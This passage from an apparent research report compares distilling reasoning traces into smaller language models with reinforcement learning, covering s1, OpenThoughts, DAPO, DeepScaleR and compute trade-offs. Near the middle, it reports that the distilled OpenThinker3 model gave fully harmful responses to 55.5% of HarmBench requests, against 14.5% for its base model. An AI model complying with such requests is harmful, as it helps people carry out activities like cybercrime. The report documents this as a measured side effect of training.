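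GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't write a long reasoning trace before they answer, so they used far fewer tokens than the students. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students' AIME traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens on another set of competition problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters uses about as much compute to write 10,000 tokens as one with 21 billion uses to write 711, so the student saves less compute than its size suggests.

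However, giving GPT-4o more tokens doesn't make up the difference. When DeepSeek took the majority vote of 64 GPT-4o answers, the AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model can notice a mistake and try another method within one long trace, but not across separate short answers.

Some of the students' lead may also come from exposure to old problems. DeepSeek took its math training problems from competitions before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests, but it acknowledges that reworded copies could remain. He et al. measured 72.9% for the 32-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024 and 59.0% on AIME 2025, a drop of about 14 points, compared with 10 for R1. The student's AIME 2025 score is still far above the AIME 2024 scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

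### Better reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's comparison depends on how well it did the reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (March 2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported reaching 50% on AIME 2024 from the same Qwen2.5-32B base, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. The researchers' first attempt, using the standard method, reached only 30%.

The model's answers to a question soon became nearly identical, so it stopped discovering better ones. The standard method limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO raised the limit to 1.28 times, which let the probability of unlikely tokens rise more in each update.

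The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from changing which questions the model trained on. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the group's average and the model learns nothing from it. The team discarded such questions and sampled others until the batch was full. The remaining gains came from changing how training treated very long answers.

Training in half the steps takes more than half the compute, because the model also has to generate the answers that are discarded. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that DAPO needed about three to six times as many samples per batch as other methods. Generating that many samples would use up much of the saving from fewer steps.

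DAPO's lead of 3 points is also small for AIME, and its team trained only on math, whereas DeepSeek included programming and science. DAPO shows that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning wasn't the best possible, but it still scores more than 22 points below the distilled student.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation would still outperform reinforcement learning with very little data in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They collected one answer from R1 to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and kept the wrong answers, about 15% of the total. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the full set for five passes. An earlier distilled model, s1, had also learned from a small set of traces, but it started from a model that had probably already gone through reinforcement learning, so Hu and colleagues used the plain base model to make the comparison fair.

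| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% | 70.1% |
| DAPO | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% | 68.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, another reinforcement learning model | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 90.7% |
| Distillation on 920 answers | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 93.8% |

The student processed 4,600 answers in training, counting repeats, while DAPO processed about 2.5 million, over roughly 5,000 steps of 512 answers each. DAPO's low score on MATH-500 is partly an artifact of its training problems, which all had whole-number answers. On one test problem, it found the right fraction and then replaced it with a whole number.

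Hu and colleagues counted words in the models' solutions to see what the student had learned. The distilled student often used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which the DAPO model almost never used. When the researchers blocked these words, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the same as DAPO's. The student sometimes expressed the same doubts in Chinese instead, so it had learned more than a vocabulary. The lower score may have other causes too, because blocking common words such as "but" could itself disrupt a model's reasoning.

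Reinforcement learning can produce this behavior in a larger model. During R1-Zero's training, such words became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" became common only after about 8,000 steps. A student trained on R1's traces learns the behavior directly from them rather than through trial and error.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well together. Luo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, using about 40,000 math problems. They started with a short limit on answer length and raised it in stages, which reduced the compute needed early in training. The resulting model, DeepScaleR, scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.8% for the original student and 40.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

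The training took 3,800 A100 hours and cost about $4,500. Luo and colleagues compare this with their estimate of 70,000 hours for repeating DeepSeek's full procedure and report an 18-fold saving. The saving comes from both the distilled starting point and the shorter answers. Their figures don't separate the two, and they leave out the cost of R1.

Such gains are easy to overstate on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had trained from the same student with reinforcement learning. Most showed no significant improvement, and some improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across the benchmarks.

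He and colleagues used the same approach on the larger students and called the results Skywork-OR1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion student | 55.5% | 39.2% | 37.6% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 70.2% | 54.6% | 47.6% |
| 32-billion student | 72.9% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 65.9% |

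After reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher than R1 in math, but not in programming. Its training settings imply that it generated about 4.3 million answers during training, somewhat fewer than the 5 million or more that DeepSeek used for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. After reinforcement learning on this similar scale, the distilled student scored 82.2% and the base model scored 47.0%. The methods and the training problems differed, and the distilled student probably wrote longer answers, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

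### Which problems a model can solve at all

Yue and colleagues offer an explanation for why distillation is such a good starting point. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were much better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds.

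In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems and tested it on similar ones.

| Reinforcement learning steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

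With so many attempts, a model could guess some AIME answers. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the easily guessed problems and read the base model's solutions to the hardest of the rest. Five of the six problems they could judge clearly had at least one valid solution. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

The result follows from how reinforcement learning works. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one, so training usually has nothing to reward. Training also makes the solutions that already work more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives.

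A teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never produce on its own. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many attempts each was given. They concluded that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

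The evidence on distillation is thinner than the evidence on reinforcement learning because it comes from one student trained on an unusually large dataset. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared DeepSeek's student with a student trained only on questions that the base model could already answer correctly. It concluded that distillation widens the range of solvable problems by adding knowledge the base model lacks, rather than through new reasoning patterns.

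Several later studies found that reinforcement learning can also widen that range. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in a synthetic test set, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller effect in a model that reads images. Before training, the model never solved mazes with two turns in up to 512 attempts, but it solved about 10% of them afterward.

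*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions it couldn't produce before. The effect may also depend on how long training lasts. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training first favors tokens that are already likely, which narrows the model's range of solutions, and may later shift toward unlikely but useful tokens, which widens it.

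These results show that reinforcement learning can sometimes go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues, who concluded that it doesn't, limited that conclusion to current methods and left open whether more training would change it. The clearest counterexamples come from puzzles and mazes, where researchers can closely control the difficulty. It is less certain how often this happens in ordinary math training.

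*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method first finds the problems that a model rarely or never solves, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This supports the view that a teacher is most useful on problems where a model's own attempts earn no reward.

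DeepSeek concluded from its comparison that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can transfer only abilities that a teacher model already has, and R1's own reasoning ability came mainly from reinforcement learning on a very large base model.

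## OpenThoughts and s1: how much teacher text a student needs

DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 samples, while Hu and colleagues needed only 920 answers from R1 to outperform reinforcement learning on the same base model. In two other projects from 2025, the s1 team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on 1,000 reasoning traces, and the OpenThoughts team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million.

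Both students became good at competition math for their size. But the small dataset worked only because the student was large and had already learned a lot of math. Smaller students gain little from 1,000 long traces and can do worse than they would with short ones.

### A thousand traces for a 32-billion-parameter student

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model that reasons at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly math problems, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each one. They then cut the collection to 1,000 examples.

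The s1 team removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They picked 384 of the final 1,000 from datasets they considered high-quality. For the rest, they dropped every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly, which left 24,496. They sorted these into fields such as geometry and quantum theory, then repeatedly chose a field at random and drew a question from it, favoring questions with long reasoning traces.

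The team didn't require the teacher's answers to be correct, and by its own grading only 53.6% of the 1,000 were. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Training it for five passes over the 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU hours.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
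| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| s1.1, with R1 as the teacher | 1,000 | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Budget forcing makes the model reason for longer. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait", so the model keeps going and sometimes finds a mistake. This uses more inference compute but no more training. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 30, with one attempt at each. The scores in that row also come from different settings, since the best AIME result needed four uses of "Wait" and scores on the other two tests were higher with fewer.

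The choice of teacher had a larger effect. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. The student's score on AIME 2025, measured without budget forcing, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

The choice of questions mattered too. A student trained on 1,000 random questions scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, and one trained on questions spread evenly across fields, regardless of difficulty, scored 26.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU hours. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the extra data brought no substantial gain, but the test is too small to rule out a useful improvement. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference on AIME runs from −13 to +20 points.

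The 7 GPU hours also exclude most of the compute behind the model. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning took about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and every trillion tokens of the student's pre-training took more than 40,000 times as much. To select the 1,000 examples, the team first had Gemini write traces for the whole collection, which came to roughly 210 million tokens, about 45 times as much text as the student trained on. Two Qwen models also attempted tens of thousands of questions.

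Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples are enough because pre-training had already exposed the student to a great deal of reasoning, and fine-tuning only activates the ability to reason. This explanation fits the dataset, in which nearly half the answers are wrong. A student can hardly learn correct math from such a set, but it can learn to work at length, check its steps and try another method.

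### A larger dataset for a smaller student

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such a dataset. In each experiment, they changed one step of the process, produced 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They then compared the students' average scores on eight tests in math, programming and science. R1 was the teacher except in experiments that tested the choice of teacher.

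The source of the questions made the largest difference. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best gave an average score of 38.8% and the worst 21.6%. Questions written by people did no better overall than questions generated by models. Mixing many sources lowered the score, from 41.3% with the two best programming sources to 36.4% with the best 16. Keeping the hardest questions, or those that drew the longest answers from a model, added 4 to 6 points over a random choice in math and programming.

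The number of different questions mattered less. For a fixed number of examples, 16 answers to each question worked about as well as one answer to each of 16 times as many questions. A dataset of 1.2 million examples therefore needs only about 75,000 questions, so a shortage of good questions limits its size much less.

Removing wrong or poor answers didn't clearly help either. In math, students trained on a random half of the answers averaged 41.6%, compared with 40.0% when a GPT model had checked them. The effect of checking may depend on the student's size. With an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, it lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%.

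The best teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Replacing R1 with QwQ raised the student's average by 1.9 points when it trained on programming questions and by 2.6 points on math questions. Guha and colleagues present this as a weaker model teaching better, because R1 averaged 65.3% across 12 tests and QwQ averaged 64.2%. But R1's lead came mainly from science and some of the programming tests. QwQ scored slightly higher than R1 on both years of AIME, so its better results as a math teacher are less surprising. QwQ and the student also come from the same developer, which may have made QwQ's text easier to learn from.

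For the final dataset, QwQ wrote the answers for 850,000 math examples, 250,000 programming examples and 100,000 science examples. The table compares the resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, with the model it was trained from and with DeepSeek's student of the same size. The OpenThoughts team ran all the tests. The LiveCodeBench problems date from June 2024 to January 2025.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
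|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | | 15.0% | 8.0% | 24.6% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion student | 800,000 | 51.3% | 38.0% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 51.7% |

The results on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench are the most convincing, because the team didn't use these tests until it had settled on a recipe. The 20-point lead on GPQA Diamond is misleading, because DeepSeek measured 49.1% for its own student, which would reduce the lead to about 5 points.

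OpenThinker3 also used more compute. In a sample of the dataset, complete traces averaged about 11,600 tokens. At that length, five passes over the full set took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or five to eight times as much as DeepSeek needed to fine-tune its student. A fairer comparison is a smaller run with 100,000 examples, in which the OpenThoughts student scored 54.3% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025, slightly above DeepSeek's student, and its fine-tuning took less compute. Better data therefore improved math performance per FLOP, at least if the count leaves out the search for the recipe. That search took more than 1,000 experiments, and generating the data for each cost about $300.

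Generating the dataset with QwQ took 22,000 GPU hours on H100 chips, and the final training run took 25,000 GPU hours on older, slower A100s. By the rules of thumb, generating the text took about a third as many FLOPs as training on it, but generation gets fewer FLOPs per second out of each chip.

The student also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a fully harmful response to 14.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a test of whether models help with activities such as cybercrime, while OpenThinker3 did so for 55.5%. The dataset contained no examples meant to preserve refusals.

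### Why a small student needs more examples

The benefit of training on Bespoke-Stratos, a set of 17,000 traces from R1, depends heavily on the student's size. Muennighoff and colleagues list 63.3% on AIME 2024 for the 32-billion-parameter student trained on it. Guha and colleagues measured 14.3% for the 7-billion-parameter student, no better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without this training.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested students of several sizes trained on the 1,000 s1 questions, with traces from either Gemini or R1, and compared them with DeepSeek's students.

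| Student's parameters | MATH-500: 1,000 Gemini traces | MATH-500: 1,000 R1 traces | MATH-500: DeepSeek's 800,000 samples | GPQA: 1,000 Gemini traces | GPQA: 1,000 R1 traces | GPQA: DeepSeek's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6% | | 81.8% | 17.7% | | 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 57.9% | 63.0% | | 24.7% | 28.8% | |
| 7 billion | 74.0% | 77.0% | 88.2% | 16.7% | 39.4% | 51.5% |
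| 14 billion | 79.4% | 84.0% | 90.4% | 41.4% | 57.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 billion | 87.0% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 59.6% |

At 32 billion parameters, a student trained on 1,000 R1 traces scores within 2 points on MATH-500 of one trained on DeepSeek's full dataset, and slightly higher on GPQA. At 7 billion, the student trained on 1,000 traces scores 11 to 12 points lower on both. The gap is largest at 1.5 billion, but part of it comes from the starting point, since DeepSeek's two smallest students began as math models and the s1 students as general ones. Zhang and colleagues also report AIME scores, but these are too noisy to rank the students. For example, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored higher than its 7-billion one.

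Even at 32 billion parameters, a student trained on 1,000 examples does worse on hard problems than one trained on 800,000. On AIME 2024, s1.1 scored about 16 points lower than DeepSeek's student.

Differences in per-step accuracy may explain why size matters so much. If a solution takes 50 steps and all of them must be right, a student that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of such solutions, while a student that is right 95% of the time completes only 8%. Long traces can help by giving the student a chance to catch its errors, but only if it recognizes them. A thousand examples can show a student what checking looks like, but they provide little practice in the algebra and number theory needed to check reliably. A large model has learned most of that math in pre-training, whereas a small one has to learn more of it from the teacher's text.

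Small students also have trouble ending their answers. When a 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained on R1's traces for the s1 questions, over 60% of its wrong answers were long and repetitive. In one answer, the model wrote "wait" 577 times and reached the length limit before giving a result. Zhang and colleagues point out that the token for ending an answer occurs only once in each trace, so the student has few examples to learn from. Five passes over 1,000 examples include that token 5,000 times, compared with 6 million times in OpenThinker3's training.

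Repetition seems to be more a sign of failure than its cause. When Zhang and colleagues raised the probability of the end token, a 7-billion-parameter s1 student's average answer shrank from 4,843 tokens to 1,984, but the student's accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 77.0%. It had not been close to solving the problems on which it looped. Cutting the loops saves more than half of the inference compute.

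### Short traces and smaller teachers

If long traces are too hard for a small student, shorter ones might work better. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by training ten Qwen and Llama students, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to the same 7,500 math problems. The long traces came from an early version of QwQ-32B, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length. A separate comparison used the 72-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as teachers. The table gives each student's average on five math tests.

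| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
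| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and all larger students did better with long ones. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. Only the three smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, and the difference was less than a point for the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

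Li and colleagues also mixed long and short traces. With one part long to four parts short, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone. Mixing text from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8%, about 6 points more than either teacher alone. These gains are plausible but uncertain, because each student had only one attempt at each problem. More than half of the long-short mixture's lead over short traces alone comes from solving three more problems on AMC 2023, a competition test with 40 problems.

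A small model can still learn from long traces, as DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did with 800,000 samples and a base model specialized in math. Li and colleagues found that the disadvantage of long traces was smaller when the student was a math model and larger when it was a plain base model. The disadvantage therefore seems to apply to small general-purpose students with only a few thousand examples.

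In the OpenThoughts experiments, too, a 7-billion-parameter student scored higher when trained on longer teacher traces. Guha and colleagues trained one on 12,000 full traces, and it averaged 51.4% on four tests. Keeping only traces of up to 8,192 tokens lowered the average to 42.3%, though this also left fewer examples. Removing the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work cut the traces to about 330 tokens and the score to 26.3%. This last result is weaker evidence against short reasoning, because a long trace with most of its text removed isn't the same as a solution written to be short.

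A smaller teacher isn't a safe default either, because results for small students were mixed in the 2026 study *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. A developer still has to try a few teachers and trace lengths on the intended student.

### What a rival's chat outputs can save

These experiments are relevant to a dispute in 2026 over whether companies can save much compute by training on a competitor's chat outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other companies of doing this with Claude. DeepSeek had written in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models when pre-training its base model, although some of the web pages it collected contained such text. That statement doesn't cover Claude or later stages of training. The main technical reason to doubt that such outputs save much compute is still Gudibande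 and colleagues' argument that imitation can't replace pre-training.

The s1 results show that a developer doesn't need a rival's logits, since text from a commercial Gemini model nearly doubled the student's AIME 2024 score. But the student started from a base model that had already taken a lot of compute to train, so the text could save only the compute for teaching it to reason. For R1, DeepSeek used far less compute on that stage than on pre-training, though a developer that relies more on reinforcement learning could save more. A closed teacher may also offer no advantage over an open one. With the s1 questions, the student did worse when taught by Claude 3.7 than by R1, which anyone can download. These results don't establish what happens with frontier models, because the students had at most 70 billion parameters, were tested on short, self-contained problems, and mostly learned from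 full reasoning traces, which some developers now hide. The experiments also can't show whether any company copied a rival's model, or how much research time it saved by doing so.

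## Reasoning traces against a larger student at equal compute

In the OpenThoughts experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student scored higher when its teacher's traces were longer. But long traces take more compute to train on, and the student then writes long answers too. A developer could instead spend that compute on a larger student trained on short answers. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options.

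Students trained on reasoning traces usually did better than students of the same size trained on short answers, and some matched students several times larger. But at equal FLOPs, a larger student trained on short answers was usually the better choice. The main exceptions were open-ended tasks, where the model has to write its own answer, and students with at least 7 billion parameters.

### One teacher with reasoning on and off

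The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Alibaba model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters on each token. Users can turn its reasoning on or off. Boizard and colleagues had it answer 1.6 million questions once with reasoning on and once with it off, so that the students' training would differ only in the kind of answer. About 1.3 million of the questions covered general knowledge, common sense, programming and math, and the other 300,000 were math problems.

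The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's text by supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. To check the results on other models, the researchers also trained Gemma 3 students with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters on 200,000 pairs of answers from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-49B.

The short answers to math problems still include some working. For one limit problem, the teacher wrote 1,417 characters with reasoning off and 11,225 with it on, reaching the same answer both times. In math, the experiment therefore compares brief working with long reasoning that includes checks and second thoughts. The difference is narrower than in *The Distillation Game*, where some students were trained only on final answers.

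The original 12 benchmarks covered general and math tasks, each in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A later version of the paper, *Scale or Reason?*, uses 18, including tests of law, programming and physics. Another language model graded the answers, with a median error of 1.2 points.

### Results at equal size

On open-ended tasks and both kinds of math test, the 3-billion-parameter student trained on general reasoning traces matched or came close to the 14-billion-parameter student trained on short answers.

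After training on the general questions, reasoning helped most on open-ended tasks and math. On general multiple-choice questions, short answers remained competitive for students below 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest student did best with short answers alone.

When the students trained only on math problems, reasoning traces gave better math scores for students with about 1.5 billion parameters or more. The traces helped with general multiple-choice questions only for students with 7 billion parameters or more, and with general open-ended tasks only at 14 billion. Larger students seem better able to apply what they learn from math traces to other subjects.

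Training on general reasoning traces and then on math traces gave the best math results for students with at least 1.5 billion parameters. The same sequence made the 0.5-billion-parameter student worse overall. Fu and colleagues saw a similar loss of general ability in 2023 when they specialized small models in math.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on how familiar the subject is to the model. In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose which entry in a list a name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" means the planet or the singer. With plenty of training examples from the same domain, a 4-billion-parameter model that scored each option without reasoning did best, averaging 81.0%. In domains the models had not trained on, reasoning was decisive. Reasoning can therefore help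 with multiple-choice tasks too, at least when the model can't rely on familiar patterns.

### What a long answer costs

Boizard and colleagues compared a reasoning student with a student of the same size trained on short answers. The reasoning student used about 7 times as much inference compute on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple-choice questions.

The table gives a rough estimate for the two students with nearly equal math scores. The assumptions are 500 tokens per short answer, seven times as many per reasoning answer, and 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token.

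| | 14 billion parameters, short answers | 3 billion parameters, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 500 | 3,500 |
| FLOPs per token | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| FLOPs per answer | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹³ |

The smaller student uses about 1.5 times as much compute per answer as the larger one. To use no more compute than the larger student, its answers could be at most 4.7 times as long. The same method suggests that the smaller student would use two to three times as much compute on general multiple-choice questions.

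The true ratio for open-ended tasks is probably somewhat higher than 1.5. Reasoning answers got shorter as the students got larger, so a 3-billion-parameter student probably writes more than the average suggests. The estimate also leaves out attention, which uses about 2% of compute at 512 tokens and 12% at 4,000, according to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025).

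*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of inference cost across runs with reasoning turned on. Those tokens can still be worth the compute. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.0% with reasoning off and 77.1% with it on, using 4.5 times as many tokens. The same compute could run an 18-billion-parameter model with reasoning off, so the trace is the better use of it if that larger model would score below 77.1%.

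The same arithmetic applies to training. If both students see the same questions once, the 3-billion-parameter student trains on seven times as much text as the 14-billion-parameter one and uses about 1.5 times as much compute. Including the compute used to generate the answers raises the ratio to about 3.4, because generating a token with the teacher takes more compute than training the small student on it. A developer who downloads the published answers doesn't need to spend that extra compute.

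### The Pareto frontier

Boizard and colleagues plotted each student's accuracy against its compute to find the Pareto frontier. A student is on the frontier if no other student in the comparison is at least as accurate for less compute. Suppose one student scores 50% with 10¹³ FLOPs per answer and another scores 55% with twice as many. Both can be on the frontier, because the first needs less compute and the second is more accurate. If a third student scored 56% with less than 10¹³ FLOPs per answer, neither of the first two would be on it.

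Students trained on short answers were on the frontier for every group of tasks, whether measured by training or inference compute. For inference compute, students trained on reasoning traces came closer to the frontier as they got larger, especially above 7 billion parameters, while short-answer students stopped improving earlier.

The summaries of the paper's two versions emphasize different parts of these results. The original says that reasoning students often match much larger short-answer students. *Scale or Reason?* says that short answers are on or near the frontier in most cases, and that reasoning reaches it only on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above.

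The detailed results are less clear-cut than the second summary. In the original version, students trained on a mix of short answers and reasoning traces reached the training-compute frontier at 0.5 billion parameters on general open-ended tasks, and at 7 billion parameters even on general multiple-choice questions.

The result for larger students has a more serious limitation. If reasoning takes seven times as much compute, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning student uses as much per answer as a 49-billion-parameter short-answer student, but the largest short-answer student in the study had 14 billion parameters. The case for reasoning at this size therefore depends on the performance of short-answer students continuing to level off, which is plausible but untested. Boizard and colleagues also note that confirming the trend would require students with more than 14 billion parameters.

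Prucs and colleagues' tests of 19 open models also suggest that small reasoning models can be efficient. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models with over 30 billion while using less compute. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for Gemma 3 27B. But the models had different developers and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Boizard and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of that effect because it kept the teacher and questions the same.

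Prucs and colleagues also found that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, usually gave the best accuracy for their compute. A sparse model can be large and still write long traces with moderate compute. The Qwen2.5 students in the controlled experiment used all their parameters on every token, so the trade-off may differ for a developer choosing between sparse models.

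### Who pays for the larger student

The comparison leaves out the students' pre-training, which favors the larger student. Each trillion tokens of pre-training takes 6.6 × 10²² more FLOPs for a 14-billion-parameter model than for a 3-billion-parameter one. If the reasoning traces average 3,500 tokens, fine-tuning the smaller student once on 1.3 million of them takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 1/800 of that difference.

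Leaving out pre-training compute makes sense for developers who can download both base models. A company that has to pre-train its own student would do far better to pre-train a small model and fine-tune it on long traces, unless it expected to serve so many answers that inference made up most of the total compute. The FLOP count also leaves out memory, and the larger model needs much more of it.

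Both groups of students learned from the same teacher, so the experiment compares two kinds of off-policy distillation. It can't show how much either group gained over a model trained without a teacher. Boizard and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. DeepSeek's R1 students improved considerably after reinforcement learning, and a student that already writes reasoning traces may gain more from that training than one that gives short answers.

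### Mixing short answers and traces

A developer can use both kinds of answer in one dataset. Boizard and colleagues also trained students with reasoning traces for 25%, 50% or 75% of the questions and short answers for the rest. In one set of runs, the students trained on the short answers first and then on the traces. In another, they trained on a mix of both from the start.

If a trace is seven times as long as a short answer, using traces for a quarter of the questions takes 2.5 times as much training compute as using only short answers. Using them for half the questions takes 4 times as much, and for all of them 7 times. The summary of *Scale or Reason?* recommends training on short answers first and then on a mix with 25 to 50% traces, which it says gives most of the accuracy gain with much less compute.

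Starting with short answers didn't make students more accurate than training on traces alone. On multiple-choice tasks, accuracy leveled off once traces made up 25% of the general training data, or 75% for math tests. On open-ended tasks, accuracy kept rising with the share of traces, so stopping at 25 to 50% gives up some accuracy.

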